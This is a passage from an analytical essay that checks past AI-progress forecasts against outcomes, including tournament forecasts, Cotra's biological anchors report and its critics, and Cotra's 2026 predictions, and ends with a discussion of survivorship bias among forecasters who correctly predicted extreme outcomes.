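Both groups again expected slower progress than occurred, but most of these results aren't misses in the strict sense. If each figure is the probability of a result at least this good, only Olympiad gold would fall above a central 90% range, and only for the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. The experts underestimated all four results but didn't clearly miss any. Their 8.6% for Olympiad gold was also close to Christiano's figure in his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

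The superforecasters responded to the MATH result, but not enough. In the first round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thought they had failed to predict Minerva and perhaps didn't have time to take it into account. They raised their forecasts in the final round but still gave the eventual score only a 9.3% chance.

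Individual forecasters can also make large corrections that fall short. After the first contest results, Lifland moved his median date for AI winning an Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033. AI won gold in 2025, eight years before his new date.

On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these results together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on progress in language models and similar systems, and if they are counted as a single event, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A reviewer therefore has some reason to think the experts understood AI progress better, but very little reason to think they were better forecasters overall.

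### Forecasts that were too high

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

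Forecasts about AI have been too high as well. Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Prieto found no overall bias. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be due to chance.

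The largest relative error was in forecasting the performance per dollar of graphics chips. The crowd's median for January 2022 was an index value of 68.8, and the actual figure was 23.2. The crowd had also been too high for June 2021, with a median of 62.9 against an actual 40.8. Both questions had closed by March 2021, before either result was known, so forecasters could not have used one miss to correct the other. Supply shortages and cryptocurrency mining probably caused a surge in chip prices after the pandemic, and that surge would account for both misses.

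Many of the benchmark misses were small in absolute terms. For example, forecasters were asked to predict the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in images. The crowd put the middle half of its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, and the result was 58.7. Hardly anyone would have planned differently because of one extra point. But the crowd assumed that almost nothing would change in four months, which was a mistake regardless of the result.

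Prieto doubted that some of these questions measured AI progress. Several were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in half a year may depend on conference deadlines. The overestimates are therefore good evidence that forecasters can err in both directions, but weaker evidence about how they judge the computing power available for AI.

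Predictions by well-known individuals lean further towards overestimation. *2025 in AI predictions* checked predictions about 2025 from the preceding years and found that most expected too much. It notes a selection effect, since people who expect little to happen seldom make notable predictions about the next year. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. The miss that recurred between 2021 and 2025 was therefore underestimating how fast language models would improve on tests at which they had recently been poor, rather than underestimating AI in general.

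### Forecasts made for 2025

In the survey with the outdated revenue figure, that underestimate had largely disappeared. The organisers recruited the survey's 421 participants mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
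| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low. These were mostly different people from the earlier forecasters, so the result doesn't show that forecasters had corrected their earlier mistake. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to underestimate benchmark scores. But participants who expected this after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, which suggests that enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the result.

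Some participants also had better information than others. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. That announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so a forecast of 40% was bold beforehand but fairly cautious afterward.

The Cybench miss has two likely causes, judging by the few dozen participants who explained their answers. Some thought the benchmark sounded hard and didn't extrapolate its trend, which was an avoidable error. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well on cybersecurity tasks might attract scrutiny. That was a reasonable guess about the companies' incentives, but it turned out to be wrong.

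Participants did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Besides underestimating revenue, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that on such questions, forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from. If so, the remedy is better data, and wider ranges until that data exists.

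### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third in that survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She then published forecasts for 2026.

The most precise forecast concerned METR's time horizon. On 14 January 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it could complete half of the software tasks that take a person that long. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would have led to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because recent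 progress might have been faster.

By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. She wrote in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. She now guessed that the actual horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

Cotra changed her mind ten months before the question resolved, so this can't count as an observed miss. The measurement behind the change was also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were compatible with almost no improvement and with a result already beyond her 80th percentile. METR had few tasks long enough to tell such models apart. Cotra relied partly on other evidence, including Opus 4.6 solving 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once and AI agents writing whole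 programs that would take a person weeks.

Cotra's median looks too low if the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, but her range has held up better than she judged. If horizons went back to doubling at their long-run rate, ten more months would take them from 12 hours to a little over 30, still below her 80th percentile. Even 100 hours would be an outcome to which she had given a chance of up to 20%. A reviewer could fairly criticise the median, though in January several people whose views she respected had told her that her forecasts were probably too aggressive.

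Cotra had also given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. She scored all ten as of 13 August in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
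| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

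She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. The number of completed tasks doesn't show this on its own. Her odds implied that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August, so at an even pace AI should have completed about three by then. It had completed three, or four if the mathematics paper counts. Her conclusion therefore depends on her judgement of how early AI completed each one. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

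She overestimated benchmarks in 2025 and probably underestimated software and mathematics in 2026, so her record doesn't show the same error every year. Revenue will be a better test of recurrence, because she already knew about a large miss when she made the new forecast. Her median for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. If revenue exceeds $300 billion, she will have been too low two years running, and an outdated starting figure could not explain the second miss.

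## Whether dissenters were right for the right reasons: the biological anchors dispute

Many people wrote objections to Cotra's biological anchors report, and some said its dates were too late. Informed opinion has since moved towards earlier dates, so these critics now look better than she does. A reviewer still has to check their reasons, because a critic can get the direction of an error right by luck or through an argument that turned out to be irrelevant.

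### Three tests of right reasons

A dissenter was right for the right reasons if she passes three tests:

1. She named the input that failed.
2. She gave a mechanism for the failure, and that mechanism then operated.
3. She got the rough size of the error right.

Getting only the direction right is easy, because a critic who guesses at random whether a date is too early or too late will be right half the time. If the critic must also guess which of Cotra's four components is at fault, the chance of being right falls to one in eight.

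The second test identifies critics who correctly predicted the direction of a forecast's error but assumed the wrong mechanism. Suppose a forecast assumes that algorithmic progress runs at 1.3x a year, and two critics call this too slow. One expects researchers to keep improving neural networks, and the other expects them to replace neural networks with something new. If progress then runs at 3x a year through improvements to neural networks, both critics were right that the forecast was too slow, but only the first was right about why. The second will probably go on expecting a replacement, even though nothing that happened supports that expectation.

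A reasonable standard for the third test is whether the dissenter's number was closer, as a ratio, to the observed value than to the value she criticised. The halfway point between the criticised 1.3x and the observed 3x is about 2x, so she would have needed to propose more than about 2x a year.

### Which inputs failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which used similar growth rates, against observed values from Epoch AI.

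| Yearly growth | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation used in training | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Alexander gives all of these except the 2.8x, which follows from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. It is a coincidence that 3.6x appears twice.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. Alexander rightly calls this impressive, since it means they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they left out the length of training runs. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

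Small differences in the yearly growth of effective compute matter because the total growth required is so large. Alexander describes the model as crossing twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6x a year and about 12 years at 10.7x. If Cotra had corrected only algorithmic progress, effective compute would have grown 8.3x a year and the crossing would have taken 13 years.

### Splitting the miss on algorithmic progress

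Hernandez and Brown, Cotra's main source, retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and they estimated that the computation required halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for most of her anchors, with a halving every two or three years.

Her miss therefore has two parts. The trend in her source was slower than the progress that followed, and she assumed an even slower rate. Counting halvings per year makes the two parts comparable, because halvings can be added, unlike yearly factors, which must be multiplied.

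| Rate | Halving time | Halvings a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slower assumption | 3 years | 0.33 | 1.3x |
| Cotra, faster assumption | 2 years | 0.50 | 1.4x |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7x |
| Observed, according to Epoch AI | 7.6 months | 1.58 | 3.0x |

With the two-year assumption, her adjustment accounts for 0.25 of a total gap of 1.08 halvings a year, or 23%. With the three-year assumption, it accounts for 33%. The source trend accounts for the rest in both cases. If the observed rate were 10x a year, near the middle of the published estimates, her adjustment would account for only 9% to 14%.

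The adjustment looks worse when measured in years. In the toy calculation from the beginning, a halving time of three years gave a date of 2041. The unchanged 16-month trend gives 2036, and 3x a year gives 2030. Her adjustment accounts for about half of the eleven years between the first and last dates, because each further increase in speed brings the date forward by less than the one before.

No measurement that Cotra had in 2020 supported 3x a year, which implies a halving time of 7.6 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its solving time every 13 months over 21 years. An older study by Katja Grace covered six fields, and Paul Christiano summarised it for Cotra as showing halving times between 13 and 36 months. A central estimate near her source's 1.7x would have been hard to criticise on that evidence.

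Her reasons for going lower were plausible too. It was hard to aim research at a model that nobody had trained, and she thought such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. But one could also argue for going higher, as Kokotajlo later did, because a measurement on an existing benchmark leaves out the new abilities that better methods bring.

Using a fixed value is harder to defend than the choice of central estimate. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would want to make it in the opposite direction. If she had shortened the 16-month halving time by the same ratio that she lengthened it, it would have been between 7 and 11 months, or 2.2x to 3.2x a year. A range that reflected her doubts would therefore have included the observed 3x. Leaving out the range was a modeler error that anyone could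 have pointed out in 2020.

### Her warning about her own research

Cotra also wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this component than on the other three. She deserves credit for saying so, since it showed readers which input to question. But a forecaster who knows little about an input should give it a wider distribution, and she gave this one no distribution.

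More research might not have led Cotra to a better central value for algorithmic progress. She knew of only two systematic studies, though she had not searched the literature thoroughly. Alexander cites later work in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. He says matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, so measuring progress on it understated progress at the frontier.

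MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a different explanation. It finds that most gains depend on scale, and that innovations that work equally well at any scale gave less than a tenfold improvement in total. Hernandez and Brown may therefore have measured small models correctly, and the mistake may have been applying their rate to very large ones.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the observed yearly fall in development cost at 3x and attributes it to new training techniques and better data. If many of those techniques help only in larger models, some of the 3x is due to higher spending, and Cotra's miss on algorithmic progress was smaller than it looks, though her miss on effective compute would be just as large.

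### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky (2021) objected to the whole method of estimating the date of AGI from biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The essay consists of imaginary conversations with people who had made such estimates. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted strong AI by 2010.

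Yudkowsky replies that the computation AGI needs depends on how much people know about building it. In his view, the requirement falls every year as knowledge grows, while the available hardware increases until it is sufficient. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster would need one graph of knowledge over time and another of the hardware required at each level of knowledge, and he says that neither is available.

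He adds an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is useless, and he thinks the same is true of comparing their computation.

Yudkowsky does fairly well on the first test, better than Alexander gives him credit for. Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was her attempt to draw the curve he said nobody could draw, and it was the input that failed. But he can't pass the test of size, because he offered no rate of his own. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander found few numbers from him beyond a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

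The mechanism is the hardest part to judge. On Alexander's reading, Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm too different to count as algorithmic progress, much as the aeroplane was something no amount of money could have bought in 1900. Alexander thinks no such shift had occurred by February 2026. He does credit Yudkowsky with a broader argument that also implies an earlier date. If deep learning would only succeed in the 2050s, the argument goes, people would probably find something better before then.

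That argument was a good reason to move some probability towards early dates, and Cotra could have used it in 2020. But almost any early arrival would have confirmed it, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky knew which route progress would take.

### nostalgebraist

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, would continue. If the trend lasted enough decades, somebody could afford any amount of computation. Alexander replies that AI seems on track to arrive before the trend breaks down, so the assumption hardly mattered. If the assumption had failed, the date would have moved later.

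nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the algorithmic-progress forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had admitted to spending little time on it. He complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Alexander calls him "spiritually correct" for seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak numbers.

He did name the input that turned out to be wrong, though as a secondary example. He didn't say the rate was too slow or give a mechanism. His remark was a reason to widen the range in both directions. That was useful advice, since Cotra's clearest error was leaving out a range, but it isn't evidence that he expected faster progress.

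### Hobbhahn

Marius Hobbhahn comes closest to passing all three tests. In his 2022 critique, he predicted that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed, and it was. He also objected to her fixed halving times, the error that a reviewer can demonstrate without knowing how the forecast turned out.

It is harder to judge whether he shortened the timeline by the right amount, because he reached his median of 2036 by changing several inputs at once, and nobody has yet observed the right values for all of them. In December 2023 he added a note to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* saying that even his aggressive prediction had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

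Hobbhahn's title might suggest that he collected only objections pointing one way, which would have guaranteed the direction of his result. He says that he gathered his disagreements first, then adapted the model, and would have argued for longer timelines if the disagreements had led there. Readers have to take his word for this, but he was aware of the risk of selection bias.

Hobbhahn also had two more years of data than Cotra. By December 2022, Epoch AI had estimated a halving time of nine months from historical data. A forecaster who used that number would have closed about four-fifths of the gap between Cotra's assumption and 3x a year. Hobbhahn's critique is therefore good evidence that faster progress was foreseeable in 2022, but much weaker evidence that it was in 2020. But his objection to the fixed values needed no new data, so it applies fully to 2020.

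### Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo admired the report but disagreed with its dates. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) quotes him calling it "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines". He compared it to a climate model and wanted everyone to derive their timelines from some variation of it.

He mainly disagreed about the training requirement, which he thought should be much lower. He also worried that it would fall faster than Cotra projected, which is a disagreement about algorithmic progress. So he identified the input that proved wrong, but as his second concern, and in the quoted passage he doesn't give a rate at which he expected the requirement to fall.

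Nobody can yet check his main objection, because nobody has trained a transformative model. Without that check, it can be hard to tell a mistaken compute requirement from a mistaken rate of algorithmic progress, since both can shift the forecast date similarly. In the toy calculation, cutting the requirement from 10^33 to 10^30 FLOP moves the date from 2041 to 2033, while correcting algorithmic progress moves it to 2030. One forecaster who changed only the requirement in Cotra's model got a median of about 2030.

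The fact that AI is ahead of the 2050s schedule therefore doesn't by itself show that Kokotajlo's main reason was right. Separate measurements of the inputs help, and they support his second concern. They also limit how far anyone can push both corrections together. Under the toy calculation, a requirement of 10^30 and progress of 3x a year would let somebody afford to train a transformative model in 2026. That would be a strong claim about the present, although Hobbhahn's allowance of up to four years for building and deploying such a model would soften it.

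### The tournament panel

The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose benchmark forecasts were too low, also forecast several of Cotra's inputs. Thirty-one or 32 of them answered each question. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared their answers with Cotra's values in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
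|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time from algorithmic progress | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar comes from her 2022 update.)

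The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, the input she got most wrong. But when Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that somebody could afford the computation by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, or to 32% with their most aggressive answers.

Spending made the largest difference. The panel expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, and doubling that every 8.4 years gives only about $300 million in 2050. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date exceeded the panel's 2024 figure. Many panelists had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had asked how much companies would be willing to pay for a transformative model.

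The panel also deserves less credit than it seems to for its better number on algorithmic progress. It was asked about matching AlexNet, the same narrow task that Hernandez and Brown had measured, whereas Cotra was forecasting a transformative model. The panel expected the compute needed for that task to halve every 19 months, slower than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had found, so it was not predicting that progress would speed up.

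Cotra's report therefore did better overall than careful generalists who had two more years of evidence. This is some evidence against the charge that she was unusually careless, though the whole panel could have shared a mistake. The panel's inputs to her model also had little to do with their beliefs. When Hadshar ran the model with those inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly.

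### Was it one bad parameter?

Alexander concludes that Cotra got almost everything right and that a single parameter ruined the result. Algorithmic progress does explain most of the gap in effective compute, and Cotra forecast spending well, while the superforecasters got it badly wrong. The very high and very low anchors also roughly cancelled out. According to Alexander, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed her estimate.

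He adds that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. This overstates the effect of the growth rates, which by themselves moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also cutting the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because he estimated that AI in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He called this second change the more debatable of the two.

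Cotra's model poses a further obstacle because it limits how far algorithmic progress can ever reduce each requirement. A comment under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quotes the limits, and the last column below shows when progress of 3x a year, starting in 2020, would reach them.

| Anchor | Assumed halving time | Largest total reduction | Limit reached at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
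| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2024 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2026 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2028 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2030 |

So far, the toy calculation has put no limit on how much algorithms can improve. With a limit of 1,000-fold, raising the rate to 3x a year only moves the date from 2041 to 2037 or 2038, because algorithmic progress stops in 2026 and the remaining gains have to come from cheaper chips and more spending. Cotra would have needed to change both the limit and the rate to get 2030.

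Alexander could reply that the rate and the limits both reflect one belief, that algorithms had only modest room to improve. That is fair, and "one bad assumption" describes the error better than "one bad parameter". But correcting one cell in Cotra's spreadsheet would not have fixed the forecast.

Yudkowsky doubts the verdict for a different reason. He argues that if adjusting the inputs can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, we might as well admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Other critics suspect that social pressure led Cotra to a respectable date, and that if she had used a faster rate, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander considered this but came to doubt it because she had so few studies to choose from.

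He also argued that rounding her source's rate up instead of down would still have left the forecast far too late. The calculation above suggests otherwise, since an equally large adjustment in the other direction gives up to 3.2x a year. She therefore had room to choose, but that doesn't show that she chose as she did because of pressure. Cotra (2022) reports in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's median of about 2050 was close to her overall view at the time. That match is equally consistent with a biased model and an honest one, because she may simply have believed her own calculation.

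### Was test-time compute the shift Yudkowsky meant?

Since 2024, AI companies have improved results by letting models do more computation while answering a question (test-time compute). Some critics reply to Alexander that this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Models kept improving anyway, so training computation was the wrong quantity to base a forecast on.

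Alexander accepts that METR's time horizons began to rise faster around 2024. He doesn't think the change was big enough to count as a new paradigm, and he doubts it would show up in a calculation covering twelve orders of magnitude. Others add that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so companies can't scale it up the way they scaled training.

Epoch AI had already estimated a nine-month halving time in December 2022, before the first models that relied on test-time compute. Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress was too slow by then, so test-time compute can't explain that error. It may still explain why AI reached some abilities sooner than its training computation would suggest. If so, Yudkowsky was right that something outside Cotra's model would matter, and he passes part of the second test, though the miss on algorithmic progress isn't evidence for his claim.

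### "Obviously wrong at the time"

In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that his essay had explained why the analysis was "obviously wrong at the time". He put more blame on Open Philanthropy, for sponsoring and citing the report, than on Cotra.

His central argument is also his strongest, and it uses nothing that Cotra lacked in 2020, although the essay appeared more than a year after her report. She could have asked why a transformative model should need about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. If there was no good reason, adding an estimate based on the computation of every animal brain in history would not have improved the average, because combining several weak estimates helps only when each has some connection to the truth.

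A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy defended the comparison with biology in the comments. He wrote that people had tried comparing evolved and engineered things in a few areas where they knew the answer, and that it "kinda sorta works". He admitted that the support, an eight-page document, was thin and that the argument was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense, but he thought it was better than the alternatives, which were mostly intuition.

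Both of them may be right, because a weak method can be the best one available. The mistake would then be to trust its output too much. But a weak method's date could be too early or too late, so the weakness alone doesn't show that 2050 was too late. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He describes his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, and that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. The essay makes a strong case that the report deserved little confidence, but a much weaker one that anyone should have expected the 2030s.

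### Did the report move opinion the right way?

Defenders of the report point to what other people believed in 2020. One commenter recalled that many people interested in AI risk had even longer timelines, and that the report argued against putting much probability on dates after 2100. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 within two years of the report. Kokotajlo confirmed in the same discussion that he saw his work on short timelines as building on hers, although another participant thought their work had little in common.

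The report affected readers differently. At least one supporter wrote that it had lengthened their timelines by showing them that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than they had thought. Yudkowsky compares the report to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance it will sink within the week. Whether that helps depends on what the passengers would have done without the expert, and nobody has measured what readers believed before and after reading the report.

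Even if the defence is right, it bears on whether Open Philanthropy should have published the report. It has little bearing on whether the missing range was a mistake, because a forecast can move people towards the truth and still contain a modeler error.

### Has anything missed yet?

Other defenders deny that the forecast failed. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the world economy to grow by about 20% to 30% a year. Most economists would consider even 6% a year implausible this century. One forecaster who takes the definition literally still has a median of about 2045 and considers 2050 reasonable.

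This is correct about the headline date. People who say that "AGI" is coming around 2030 often mean something that would arrive before economic growth reaches 20% a year, so they may disagree with Cotra less than their dates suggest. The choice of milestone also affects the verdict on Yudkowsky. A commenter estimated that his informal remarks implied a date between 2028 and 2030 for AI that could take over the world, and that Cotra's report implied about 2056. By those dates, Yudkowsky's forecast does better if such AI arrives before about 2037, which the commenter thought only 55% likely.

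Despite this objection, the inputs can already be judged. Cotra assumed a rate of algorithmic progress for the 2020s, which are more than half over. If transformative AI arrives in 2052 after a decade of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, Cotra's median will have been right because a second error, perhaps in the training requirement, cancelled the error in the assumed rate. Cotra would then fail the same tests as a critic who was right by luck.

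### Private dissent at Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky wrote his 2025 post to ask whether people inside Open Philanthropy had disagreed with the report at the time. He recalled staff telling him that the report's views were representative and would influence funding. As he remembered it, leaders who disagreed mostly expected AI to arrive later than Cotra did.

The replies conflict. The researcher who defended the biological comparison, and who had some inside knowledge, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020. He didn't think this view affected grants for technical research much, since people prefer to prepare for AI arriving early, when their work can make more difference. He also remembered a staff member refusing to tell him what they believed, so that grantees would not copy it.

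Another commenter wrote that many staff had expected AI in less than 30 years, and that most of the money for AI safety went to projects aimed at earlier dates. As evidence he cited a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation. Karnofsky had put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10% and said this belief was important to how highly he ranked the cause. A reviewer can rely on the post because it is dated, but it doesn't record a disagreement, since a 10% chance within 20 years is compatible with Cotra's distribution.

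A third described a confidential 2018 talk by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously and asked the audience not to repeat this, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. If the account is accurate, the published record understates how many people expected AI early.

These accounts can all be true, because an organisation can publish one median while many of its staff hold another. They are also recollections from years later, and none of them mentions anyone who disputed the rate of algorithmic progress. According to one commenter, the footnotes of Cotra's report mention advisers whom she respected and who had shorter timelines. Those advisers disagreed with her about horizon lengths, which affect how much computation training needs, but the estimate that proved wrong was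 how fast that need falls.

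## Why successful dissenters can mislead

Some readers of the biological anchors report thought its dates were too late and others thought they were too early, but people now quote mainly the first group. This is survivorship bias, in which people remember successful dissenters and forget unsuccessful ones. It can make correct calls look like insight even if luck would have produced just as many.

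Suppose 200 forecasters hold independent views, and each view has a 5% chance of matching some extreme outcome. About ten of them will match it without any insight. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. A reviewer who looks for people who predicted the outcome will therefore almost certainly find several, all with dated posts and most with reasons for their prediction.

A second success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of those ten also matches a second, unrelated extreme outcome by luck. Three in a row would be hard to explain by luck, but only if the crowd numbered 200, and readers of a successful forecast rarely know how many people made forecasts.

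### Denrell and Fang's evidence

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that successfully predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. This is a stronger claim than attributing such successes to luck alone, which would make successful forecasters no better or worse than anyone else. Denrell and Fang derived their claim from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

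*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes how Denrell and Fang analyzed survey predictions that about 50 economists made between July 2002 and July 2005. They called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists with the best record of predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, was off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

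The economist Sung Won Sohn visited a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while others expected both to weaken. He was right and came first in the survey, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

In the laboratory, too, people who made wild bets that paid off were on average the worst predictors. Denrell chose the Journal's data because he thought those economists had no incentive to be bold, but Laster, Bennett and Geoum had found that economic forecasters who gain from publicity stray further from the consensus. Sohn's success made headlines, so the economists in the survey may have had that incentive. The experiments help to answer this doubt because their participants had no public reputation to build.

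The trading blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data are too few. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's rate of extreme hits and average error. If the 50 economists were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But they all forecast the same economy over the same three years, so the real uncertainty is larger.

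Another objection on the blog was that the result is partly built into the measure, since anyone who often strays far from the average forecast will usually have large errors. That is true when the average is fairly accurate, but Denrell and Fang give the same explanation for the result. The data could have come out differently if the economists who strayed had known something the others didn't.

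### Why overreaction produces hits

Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. As Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, and some of those predictions come true.

A small model shows how this works. Let outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call any outcome above 2 extreme. Before each outcome, a forecaster sees a signal, which is the outcome plus a random error. Her best forecast is:

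forecast = signal ÷ (1 + variance of the error)

If the error in a forecaster's signal varies as much as the outcome does, her forecast should be half the signal. An overreacting forecaster reports the signal unchanged. For comparison, an expert has much better evidence, with an error variance of 0.1, and weighs it correctly. In 1,000 questions, about 23 outcomes will be extreme.

| Forecaster | Extreme outcomes called correctly | False alarms | Average squared error |
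|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, weak evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
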